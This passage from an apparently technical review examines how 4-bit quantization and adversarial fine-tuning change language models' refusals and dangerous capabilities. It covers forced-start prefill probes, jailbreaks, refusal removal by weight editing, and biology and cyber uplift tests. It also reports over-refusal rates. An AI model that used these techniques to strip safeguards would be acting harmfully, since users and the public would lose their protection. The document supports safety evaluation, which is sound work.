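The highest figure, 21%, comes from an open-ended dataset of multi-turn conversations in which another model, Llama Guard 3, labeled the replies. Hua and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 was often wrong when it flagged replies on two of their other open-ended datasets, and they advise caution about the flip rates there. On two datasets with fixed answers, which needed no judge model, 13–14% of answers switched even though the averages stayed stable, and this figure is probably more reliable.

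### Larger models and other languages

These results are weak evidence about large models. Neither Kadadekar nor Chen and colleagues tested a model above 7 billion parameters, and Agnihotri and colleagues tested none above 4 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model in the bias study is less than half the size of Gemma 4 31B and about a fiftieth the size of GLM-5.2. The lack of evidence on refusal in models above 30 billion parameters is therefore the most important gap for anyone who evaluates frontier open-weight models.

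The evidence is mixed on whether rounding affects larger models less. Hua and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports that the audit of 66 variants found larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods. Kaya cites a study of GGUF builds in which failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. Even if size does help, these studies don't show how much a 4-bit build of a 700-billion-parameter model would change.

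Most of the refusal tests are also in English. *Preserving Fairness and Safety* is the main exception, with safety tests in English, Korean and Arabic on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quantization generally made the models less safe, especially outside English. One plausible reason, suggested in the paper, is that developers usually put less effort into refusal training in other languages, so refusal may be weaker there to begin with. An English-only test could then overstate how well a build refuses for the many users who write in other languages.

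### Why the studies disagree

The models differ in how firmly they refuse. SmolLM3-3B, already the easiest to attack in its study, lost the most. Kaya cites work by Razan and Shivam in which the refusals that were weakest at full precision were the ones that failed at 4 bits. This matches the bias study's finding about uncertain answers. Knowing which answers are weak at full precision helps predict which will change, but not whether the overall rate will rise or fall.

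"4-bit" also covers procedures that produce different errors, including plain rounding, AWQ, GGUF recipes that keep some parts at higher precision, and methods that retrain the model. Kadadekar and Kaya both found only small changes with Q4_K_M, using different prompts and judges. That makes it the best-supported 4-bit format, but the evidence comes from fewer than ten small models. When a method uses sample text or training examples, two people can get different builds from the same program. Chen and colleagues' results are an extreme case, but they show why a description of a build should include the calibration data.

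The choice of prompts affects which changes a study can detect. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of AdvBench requests before quantization, so any sizable change on that test had to be an increase in compliance. On jailbreaks that already work some of the time, the compliance rate can move either way. *Preserving Fairness and Safety* summarizes work by Belkhiter and colleagues, who found that quantized models resisted jailbreaks transferred from other models better than the originals did but were more vulnerable to direct attacks.

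Labels can also change between runs of the same weights. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 prompts with different random seeds and temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of decisions that flipped rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at 1. The judge adds further errors, as the two refusal rates for Mistral 7B and the looping replies of Qwen3-1.7B show. Random variation and judge errors could account for all of a 3- or 4-point difference between two studies, or between two builds tested once on a few hundred prompts. The losses of 50 points or more in Kadadekar's study are too large to be random variation, but a difference in prompt formatting could account for some of them.

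## Comparing one quantized build with its original

When a 4-bit build has a refusal rate a few percentage points lower than its original's, the cause may be the rounding, the judge or chance. Kaya's single-author preprint of November 2026 describes a test that can distinguish these causes. It covers only three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B), so the method will probably carry over to other models better than the results.

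### The steps of the test

1. Send the same prompts to both builds, with the same template and settings.
2. Have a judge model read each full reply and decide whether it does what the prompt asked. Kaya's judge chose between complying, partly complying, not complying and incoherent, and the first two counted as compliance.
3. Have a person label a sample of the replies without knowing which build wrote them.
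4. Put an 8-bit build through the same steps. Its rounding error is very small, so it shows how much the labels change when nothing important has changed.
5. Calculate the paired shift, which is the difference between the two builds' rates on the same prompts, and test whether chance could explain it.
6. Compare the shift with an equivalence margin, the largest difference that the evaluator has decided in advance to treat as negligible. Kaya used 5 percentage points.

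Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them, but kept the plan in a private repository instead of a public registry.

The study used two settings. In the free start, the model received jailbreak prompts and generated its whole reply. In the forced start, it received plainly harmful requests and continued from the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. Refusal acts mostly through the first few tokens, so the forced start shows how easily a build complies once those tokens are supplied. The forced start is a probe, not a realistic attack, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals directly.

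### Counting the prompts that changed

The clearest result comes from Llama-3.2-3B in the free start. Of the 400 prompts Kaya held back for this test, the original complied with 45.0% and mlx-lm's default 4-bit build with 34.8%. The counts are below.

| | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build did not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not | 13 | 207 |

The builds agree on 333 prompts, so only the other 67 show the direction of any change. If quantization had no net effect, each of the 67 would be equally likely to move either way, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test gives the probability that 67 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 54 to 13, which is about 1 in 2 million. The paired shift is (13 − 54) ÷ 400, a fall of 10.3 points.

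Using the same prompts makes the estimate much more precise. The standard error of a paired shift is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*,

where *b* and *c* are the numbers of prompts that changed in each direction and *n* is the number of prompts. Here it comes to 2.0 points. Treating the two rates as independent samples would give 3.4 points, and an evaluator would need about three times as many prompts to make up the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired analysis for this reason whenever two models answer the same questions. The gain is free, since both builds have to answer the prompts anyway.

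Without held-out prompts, Kaya would also have reported two large effects instead of one. On the 200 development prompts, which were run first, 4-bit Llama complied 14.5 points less often than its original, and 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often. On the 400 new prompts, Llama's fall shrank to 10.3 points and Qwen3-4B's rise shrank to 3.8. Qwen3-4B's rise was no longer significant after a correction for running several tests.

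### Label churn and the 8-bit baseline

An 8-bit build assigns nearly the same probability to a given text as the original model. But Kaya found that the judge's label changed for 9.6% of forced-start prompts with the 8-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% with Llama-3.2-3B's and 3.0% with Qwen3-4B's. The harmful-output rates changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, respectively, and all three confidence intervals included zero.

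For Qwen2.5-3B, labels changed on 54 of 562 prompts (9.6%). The 0.7-point shift is a net increase of four harmful replies, so 29 replies became harmful and 25 stopped being harmful. Fifty-four coin tosses would often give a split at least as uneven.

The labels change so easily because Kaya used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply continues from a different word. Only 8% of replies from the 8-bit Qwen2.5-3B matched the original's token for token. Rerunning the original gave identical text every time, so the software did not cause the differences.

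A simple model shows which labels change. Suppose each prompt has a margin *m*, the model's distance from the boundary between complying and refusing, and rounding adds a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The chance that the label flips is then

Φ(−|*m*| ÷ σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A prompt right on the boundary flips half the time, one that is σ away flips 16% of the time, and one that is 2σ away flips 2% of the time. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested this model on reward models, which score answers and so have a margin that researchers can measure. In 30 combinations of model and quantizer, 89–100% of the flips came from comparisons within 2σ of the boundary. A chat reply has no single margin, but the same reasoning explains the 8-bit result. If about as many prompts lie just on one side of the boundary as on the other, the flips cancel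 and the rate stays put.

At 4 bits, label churn rose to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. Even these rates are close to those seen in ordinary use. When Kaya sampled replies with some randomness, as most chat programs do, two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit build on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%. The difference was not significant for either model.

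*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators should report such flips as well as averages. This makes sense because an individual user may get a refusal from one build and an answer from the other. But a flip rate means little until the evaluator knows how many answers would flip without quantization.

In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested two models that choose one answer from a fixed list. They counted how many of 2,400 decisions changed when they restarted the server, switched software, changed how many requests ran together, or used a different low-level routine for the same calculation.

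| What changed | Share of decisions that changed |
|---|---:|
| Something other than quantization | 0–0.92% |
| 8-bit quantization, same software | 0.88–2.12% |
| 4-bit quantization, same software | 3.50–5.79% |

The 4-bit effect was clearly above the noise in both models, but the 8-bit effect sometimes wasn't. For the smaller model, restarting a server that ran one 4-bit format changed 20 decisions, while quantizing the original to GGUF Q8_0 changed 21. These models only pick from a list, so their churn is lower than that of chat models, and the percentages don't apply to chat models. An evaluator of chat models should still run the original and the build in the same software and repeat at least one of the runs after a restart.

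An 8-bit build is an imperfect baseline because it also has rounding errors. One of Kaya's, the Q8_0 build of Llama-3.2-3B, complied 2.8 points less often than its original, although the difference was not significant after correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a stricter baseline, two random samples from the unmodified model for every prompt. The true difference between them is zero, so any consistent difference points to a fault in the test. This baseline requires one extra run of the original. The 8-bit build measures something slightly different, how much a harmless change to the weights disturbs the labels, so an evaluator who has the compute for both should run both.

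### How many prompts a test needs

The number of prompts depends on the smallest shift worth detecting and on the churn, because churn is what hides a shift. Let *d* be the expected churn and *δ* the shift, both as fractions. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the shift, the formula in the sample-size code that Zarathu publishes, which credits a 1987 paper by Connor, becomes

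*n* = [(1.96 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − *δ*²)) ÷ *δ*]².

With 18% churn and a shift of 5 points, the first term is 1.96 × 0.424 = 0.832 and the second is 0.84 × 0.421 = 0.354. Dividing their sum by 0.05 gives 23.7, and squaring that gives about 563 prompts. Kaya's forced-start set has 562 prompts, so it was just large enough to detect a 5-point shift.

| Churn | 5-point shift | 3-point shift | 2-point shift |
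|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 312 | 870 | 1,960 |
| 18% | 563 | 1,568 | 3,530 |
| 25% | 783 | 2,178 | 4,904 |

The number of prompts needed roughly quadruples if the shift to be detected is halved, and falls by half if the churn is halved. Many refusal benchmarks have a few hundred prompts, which is enough to detect a shift of 7 or 8 points at 18% churn but far too few to detect one of 2 points. A short pilot gives a rough value for *d*.

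The formula assumes the standard large-sample version of McNemar's test. Kaya used the exact version, which is somewhat less likely to detect a real shift, according to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. A common correction adds about 40 prompts in the 563-prompt case.

### When a build counts as equivalent

A test that finds no significant shift may have been too small to detect one. To claim that two builds behave alike, an evaluator has to rule out a shift large enough to matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, which is to choose a margin beforehand and check whether the entire 90% confidence interval for the shift lies inside it. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each, one to rule out a shift above the margin's upper limit and one to rule out a shift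 below its lower limit.

In the forced start, the 90% interval for the difference between 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B and the original was −3.0 to +3.0 points by the judge's labels, so Kaya could call the two equivalent within 5 points. The human labels also gave an estimate close to zero, but they cover far fewer replies, and their interval of −9.1 to +10.7 points was too wide to support the same claim.

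The same check weakens a reassuring result about Q4_K_M. Kaya found no significant shift in either of the two models tested in that format. For Llama-3.2-3B, compliance rose by 2.5 points, with a 95% interval of −0.8 to +6.0. The corresponding 90% interval, about −0.4 to +5.4, extends just past the margin, so the result is inconclusive. For Qwen2.5-3B, the interval is within the margin.

Showing equivalence takes slightly more prompts than finding a difference. At 18% churn, if the true shift is zero, about 620 prompts give an 80% chance that the 90% interval will fall within 5 points of zero. A 2-point margin requires about 3,850 prompts.

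The margin also has to suit the starting rate. When Kaya sent the plainly harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B with no opening supplied, the original complied with 1.6% of them and the 4-bit build with 4.3%. The 95% interval for the shift was +1.2 to +4.3 points, which is inside the 5-point margin, so the build would pass as equivalent even though it gave harmful answers to 24 requests, compared with the original's 9. Tomek and colleagues generally advise basing the margin on the consequences of acting on the result. For requests that the original almost never fulfills, a margin of 1 point, or a limit on the ratio of the two rates, would be easier to defend than 5 points.

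### Why the judge and the human labels differ

When given eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful output more often than the original model, but the size of the increase depends heavily on who labeled the replies. The rate rose by 6.2 percentage points (from 18.0% to 24.2%) according to the judge's labels and by 19.4 points according to the human labels.

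Across the original and the 4-bit build, the judge rated 21.1% of replies as harmful, compared with 38.3% under the human labels. Part of this gap comes from replies that were cut off. Kaya stopped every reply at 128 tokens, and 85% of the 4-bit build's replies reached that limit. Many opened with something like a refusal, began to comply and then broke off. Under the human labels, a reply was harmful once it had clearly started to provide what was requested, while the judge tended to look for harmful content already in the text.

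In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) argues that a judge's biases cancel when it rates a model before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. This is true of a bias that adds the same number of points to both rates, but a judge that misses a fixed proportion of harmful replies also shrinks the difference between the rates. Since 86–92% of the judge's harmful labels matched the human labels, it must have caught only about half of the harmful replies. If it missed the same proportion in both builds, a true shift of 13 to 15 points would have appeared as 6.2 points.

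The rest of the gap may come from the small human sample. Kaya labeled pairs of replies from three groups.

| Judge's labels for the pair | Pairs | Pairs with human labels | Prompts each labeled pair stands for |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One harmful, one not | 101 | 101 | 1 |
| Both harmful | 68 | 25 | 2.7 |
| Neither harmful | 393 | 25 | 15.7 |

In the first group, only the 4-bit reply was harmful in 34 pairs and only the original's in 9, according to the human labels. Both replies had the same label in the other 58. That group therefore contributes (34 − 9) ÷ 562 = 4.4 points to the shift, and the remaining 15 points come from just 50 labeled pairs. Each pair in the last group stands for 15.7 prompts, or 2.8 points, so a net difference of five such pairs would add 14 points.

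This is why the 95% interval for the human estimate is so wide, from 6.0 to 33.4 points. The size of the shift is uncertain, but its direction is well supported, because the judge, the human labels and a second judge model all show the same direction, and the 34-to-9 split is very unlikely to be due to chance. All the human labels come from Kaya, who saw the two replies side by side in random order, so a second annotator would be worth adding.

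### Lower compliance and over-refusal

The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts. This could mean that the build is safer, or that it refuses anything that resembles a jailbreak, even harmless requests. Researchers call refusals of harmless requests over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to kill a Python process, and notes that training a model to refuse more harmful requests often makes it refuse more harmless ones like this too.

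Kaya also compared the two builds on two sets of harmless prompts. On 250 plain ones, the 4-bit build refused about as often as the original. On 210 phrased like jailbreaks, the refusal rate rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, with 17 prompts changing from answered to refused and five changing the other way. This evidence is weaker than for the main result because Kaya had not planned the comparison and did not correct its *p*-value (0.017) for multiple tests.

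The fall in harmful compliance was larger than the rise in over-refusal, 10.3 points against 5.7, so the build might still seem better at telling the two apart. Points are misleading here because the rates start from very different levels. Psychologists measure discrimination with *d*′, which converts each rate to a position on the normal curve and takes the difference:

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(compliance with harmless prompts) − Φ⁻¹(compliance with harmful prompts).

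This gives 1.31 − (−0.13) = 1.44 for the original and 1.03 − (−0.39) = 1.42 for the 4-bit build. The figures are approximate because the judge used slightly different labels for the two kinds of prompt. They suggest that the build distinguishes harmful from harmless requests about as well as the original but refuses more of both.

The other models moved in the opposite direction. Quantizing to 4 bits lowered Qwen3-4B's refusal rate by 8.6 points on harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks and Qwen2.5-3B's by 6.4 points on plain harmless prompts, though the second drop was not significant after correction. A test with only harmful prompts would have missed all these changes. The harmless prompts should match the style of the harmful ones, since Llama's over-refusal appeared only in that style.

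### Whether the size of the error matters

A shift like Llama's has two possible explanations. Any disturbance of that size might make the model refuse more, in which case the direction of the shift is a property of the model. Or the direction might depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors in that build. Kaya distinguished between these explanations by making fake rounding errors.

Let *W* be a matrix of original weights and *E* the matrix of rounding errors, so that the 4-bit build behaves like *W* + *E*. Kaya built 16-bit models with the following changes:

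- the mirrored error, *W* − *E*, in which every weight moves equally far in the opposite direction
- three shuffled errors, which keep the same values within each group of 64 weights but in a different order
- three random errors, drawn from a normal distribution and scaled to the same overall size in each row
- half the real error and twice the real error

The table shows the resulting shifts for the two models whose real builds had moved, each in the setting where it had done so.

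| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful output (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six shuffled and random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

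The effects of the six fake errors roughly cancel out. The mirrored error moves each model in the opposite direction from the real error, and the shift grows almost in proportion to the size of the real error. Neither mirrored result is significant alone, but each differs clearly from the real build's result. Kaya concludes that the direction of the shift depends on the specific rounding error and not on its size.

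The case is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's three shuffled errors change refusal by an average of −4.8 points, almost half of the real shift, so some of the effect may come from the mix of error values and not their exact arrangement. The changes from Llama's fake errors also range from −7.3 to +6.5 points. Rounding therefore doesn't seem to be uniquely harmful, since an arbitrary disturbance of the same size can also move refusal by several points, and its size doesn't predict the direction. Six fake errors per model are too few to say how unusual the real one is.

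The usual summaries of a build, such as bits per weight and likelihood, therefore can't replace a refusal test. Three builds of Llama-3.2-3B at exactly 4.50 bits per weight gave different results: −10.3 points with plain rounding, −5.2 with GPTQ and +1.0 with AWQ. Kaya measured likelihood as the probability each build assigned to the original's replies to harmless prompts, which is closely related to perplexity. The half-size error made Llama's perplexity only about 0.5% worse, yet compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points. In Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 reduced likelihood more than any other working format but left forced-start behavior unchanged.

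Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou found the same disconnect in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* when they compressed a model's working memory instead of its weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Measurements inside the network can't yet replace testing a build's behavior. Kaya measured how far each build moved along the internal direction that controls refusal, and several builds moved nearly as far as 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B without becoming more compliant.

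### Common mistakes

- Judging refusals by keywords. Besides the errors seen in Kadadekar's study, a phrase search can't work in a forced start, where the supplied words take the place of the refusal.
- Cutting replies short. The judge and the human labels disagreed on 27.9% of Qwen2.5-3B's truncated replies but only 12.9% of its complete ones. If longer replies cost too much, the evaluator can rerun a subset. Kaya tripled the limit for 150 prompts and found that Llama's shift stayed at −10.7 points while Qwen2.5-3B's went from +4.0 to +6.0.
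- Relying on a single label per prompt. One changed answer is weak evidence that quantization did anything. Sampling several replies to each prompt and averaging them reduces the noise, and in an example by Miller, four replies instead of one halve the variance. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose, since that changes the behavior under test.
- Leaving out the baseline. An evaluator who saw 18% of labels change at 4 bits might blame quantization for all of it, although an 8-bit build of the same model changes about 10%. For the llama.cpp builds, Kaya also made a separate 16-bit reference in llama.cpp.
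- Counting rewordings as separate prompts. Six versions of one question tend to get the same answer, so they carry less information than six different questions. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make a standard error three times too small. The remedy is to treat the question as the unit of analysis.
- Testing a reasoning model in one mode only. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on harmful advice and found that its answers hardly changed while it reasoned first, but shifted steadily with the share of harmful training data once reasoning was off. The cause there was training and not quantization, but people who run models at home often turn reasoning off to save time, so the comparison should cover both modes.

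## Testing the worst case for capability and for refusal

Comparing a 4-bit build with its original shows how rounding affected refusals. A worst-case claim must also account for the other changes someone seeking harmful help could make to the model, which can go far beyond rounding its weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to consider all the versions others could make after release. It calls capability testing after adversarial fine-tuning necessary before release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst case.

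A model usually shows its highest capability and its lowest refusal rate in different configurations. Getting the highest capability tends to take high-precision weights, good tools, ample computing time and further training on relevant tasks. The lowest refusal rate requires only a change to the weights that stops the model from refusing, and the altered model doesn't have to be good at anything. Testers looking for the highest capability also have to remove refusals first, because a capability test counts a refusal as a failure.

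### OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss is a detailed public example of a worst-case test. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, strong machine-learning skills and the ability to collect specialist data. They played this attacker themselves, with the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

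Rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate to nearly 0%. With mild adjustment of the training settings, the model kept its general ability on benchmarks such as GPQA. An attacker with the resources for this training can therefore remove almost all of the model's refusals with little loss of capability.

Wallace and colleagues then trained the model further to search the web and answer specialist questions in biology. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final measurement and used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training.

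Biology scores rose substantially after fine-tuning, partly because the model no longer refused. On a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Testing only the released model would have missed this ability. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

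The cybersecurity training achieved much less. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of the model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals could not improve these results because the original model had never refused the tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

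Other ways of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points on the cyber tests. Wallace and colleagues also estimated, from a fitted curve, that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts while searching open-source code in private, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

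### Results against o3 and other open models

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It did no better than o3 on any cyber test. In four outside biology tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it was about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

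The fine-tuned model generally beat the other open models in biology as well. However, Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models or give them the same tools, and they acknowledge that this underestimates the other models' worst case. The unequal treatment exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers already have, which strengthens the conclusion that the added risk is small. It also means the study gives no estimate of how dangerous the other models could become.

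Comparing a new model with existing ones can hide a growing overall danger. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release looks harmless by this measure, but ten of them could add up to a large change. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

The study probably somewhat underestimates the model's maximum capability because the specialist training data was limited, the scaffolds were simple, and the researchers didn't restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI's model card lists which recommendations the company adopted and which it didn't, so readers can judge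 what the testers left out.

The study does not state the number format of the fine-tuned models, and we can't infer it from the release's 4-bit format because the study used a near-final checkpoint instead of the released one. An attacker who trains the downloaded weights would normally unpack them to 16 bits first and could leave the result in that format. If the researchers tested at 4 bits, rounding could have hidden a little of the capability that this attacker would have.

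Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reported no other known frontier open-weight model with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. Governments sometimes test models before the weights come out, when the findings can in principle still affect the release. UK AISI and CAISI did this with Kimi K3.

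### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 with refusals intact

In its capability tests for the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI switched off the closed models' external, or system-level, safeguards but left the refusals trained into the weights active in every model. It did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, so the model's capability scores reflect only what it does with them in place. TechInformed reports that the closed models in the Kimi K3 assessment also ran without system-level safeguards.

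This arrangement is reasonable for comparing models, since each keeps its trained refusals, but it is less suitable for measuring the most GLM-5.2 can do. CAISI describes its refusal results as a lower bound on ease of misuse, and its capability scores are a lower bound too. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench with its refusals intact, no extra training and a limit of 300 messages per task, and an attacker could change all three conditions.

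Refusals probably had little effect on that score, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks in CAISI's safeguard test. But even if those ten were a random sample, zero refusals would be consistent with up to 9 refusals among the other 31 tasks, at the 95% confidence level. Checking the transcripts of all 41 would show how many it refused. CAISI gives no refusal rate for its other main cyber test, a set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, of which GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%.

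CAISI measured whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. These results describe the model's willingness to help and can't support a claim about its ability to cause biological harm. Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuning produced the largest gains in biology, so a separate capability test with refusals removed would be most valuable there.

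Jailbreaks are a poor substitute for removing the refusals. The most effective public jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's answers to malicious cyber requests, so a tester who relied on it might wrongly conclude that the model lacked skill. Altering the weights to remove refusals can also damage a model, but testers can check for that with an ordinary benchmark, as OpenAI did with GPQA.

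### What 4 bits cost on short tests

The format matters much for a capability ceiling only if rounding noticeably affects capability. Agnihotri and colleagues measured how rounding changed Qwen3-4B's scores on GPQA and on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and basic science (ARC). The table gives the original model's scores and the changes in percentage points.

| Format | MMLU | ARC | GPQA |
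|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BF16 (score) | 71.64% | 49.67% | 37.33% |
| 8-bit integer | +0.29 | −0.67 | +2.34 |
| 4-bit AWQ | −1.17 | −4.00 | +1.34 |
| 4-bit integer | −4.39 | −5.00 | −1.66 |

The paper gives a sample size of 300. A paired comparison would need the individual answers. Without them, the best available standard error for a difference on ARC is about 4.1 points, so even the 5-point fall could be due to chance. The MMLU scores aren't multiples of 1/300, which suggests a larger sample, so the 4.39-point fall is probably better evidence of a real loss. The simple 4-bit build did worse than AWQ on all three tests.

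### Long tasks and accumulated errors

A loss of one or two points on single questions could matter much more in a long task. If an agent must complete *n* steps, each with an independent success rate *p*, and one failure ends the attempt, it succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. The simulated network attack that the British and American institutes gave to Kimi K3 has 32 steps. At that length, lowering *p* from 99% to 98% would lower the chance of success from 72% to 52%.

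Real agents can often notice a mistake and try again. If the agent in this example had one independent second chance at every step, its failure rate per step would fall from 1% to 0.01%, or from 2% to 0.04%. Its overall success rates would then be 99.7% and 98.7%, nearly closing the gap. So how much quantization lowers success on long tasks depends heavily on how many errors the task allows.

Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* with models of 9 to 35 billion parameters, acting as customer-service agents that had to call the right tools over many turns. They ran about 456 conversations per number format for each combination of model and subject (telecoms or retail). None of the ten combinations showed a reliable change in the final score at 4 bits.

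In the telecoms tasks, the share of Gemma-4-31B's tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% at 16 bits to 38.3% at 4 bits, but its final score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the model recovered from failures equally often in both formats. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores, counting a conversation as failed after more than two errors, the gap between the formats grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

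This calculation used existing conversations, so an agent that faced the tighter limit might behave differently. The effect also appeared in only one combination. Qwen-3.6-27B made almost no such errors at 16 bits, and quantization added few. The 4-bit Gemma mostly repeated the original's mistakes more often. Only 3 of its 1,646 invalid calls named a tool that the original had never wrongly tried.

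The result from Jang and colleagues suggests that format matters more for some cyberattacks than for others, though they did not test cyberattacks. Someone developing an exploit on their own computer can fail hundreds of times without consequence, so a 4-bit build may serve them nearly as well as the original. Someone inside a company's network may have to stop after a few suspicious errors, so a test with unlimited retries could overstate what a 4-bit build can do there.

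### Results from other agents

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique et al., 2026) tested four models on competitive programming problems and let them run and revise their code. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis et al., 2026) tested whether Qwen models could find an input that triggers a known software flaw. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) collected results on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software-engineering tasks that take an agent about 150 tool calls on average. The table shows the share of tasks solved, or the final score in the customer-service tests.

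| Model and task | Original | 4-bit build | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, software flaws | 60% | 63% | García-Carrasco and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, software flaws | 47% | 50% | García-Carrasco and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, programming | 13.9% | 10.7% (AWQ), 11.0% (GPTQ) | Mehboob and colleagues |
| Gemma-4-31B, telecoms service | 66.7% | 65.4% | Jang and colleagues |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, telecoms service | 96.3% | 96.9% | Jang and colleagues |
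| Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSWE | 40.4% | 36.3% | Kim |

Several of these samples are too small to rule out a substantial loss. García-Carrasco and colleagues ran each configuration 30 times, so at success rates near 60%, the difference between two configurations has a standard error of nearly 13 points. Mehboob and colleagues found no significant loss in any model after correcting for multiple comparisons. But with AWQ, the 32-billion-parameter model solved the problem in 37 of 345 attempts instead of 48, a fall of 3 points that removed nearly a quarter of its successes. On hard tasks that a model rarely completes, a drop of a few points can be a large share of its successes.

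Other work suggests that the loss depends on the kind of task. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dong and colleagues, which found that 4-bit quantization lowered performance by 1–3% on tool use and planning workflows but by 10–15% on real-world applications. It is therefore risky to estimate the loss on a dangerous task from a short test of tool calls.

The choice of which tasks to score can reverse a comparison between two builds. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) measured how well agents continue after a tool fails. With one Llama model and prompt, the 4-bit build appeared 17.5 points better than the 8-bit build when each was scored on the tasks it could complete when no tool failed. The difference disappeared on the nine tasks that both could complete. Across all twenty tasks, the 8-bit build was 28.3 points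 better because it could complete many more of them when no tool failed. An evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do needs the result for all the tasks.

### When a quantized build does better

The most precise build does not always score highest under a time limit. García-Carrasco and colleagues stopped every run after two hours. On the four hardest tasks, the 8-bit build of Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 8 of 12 runs and the 16-bit original in 4. The original reached the time limit in 7 of its runs. It generated 23.3 tokens per second, compared with 41.5 for the 8-bit build. At the original's speed, two of the 8-bit build's successful runs would not have finished in time.

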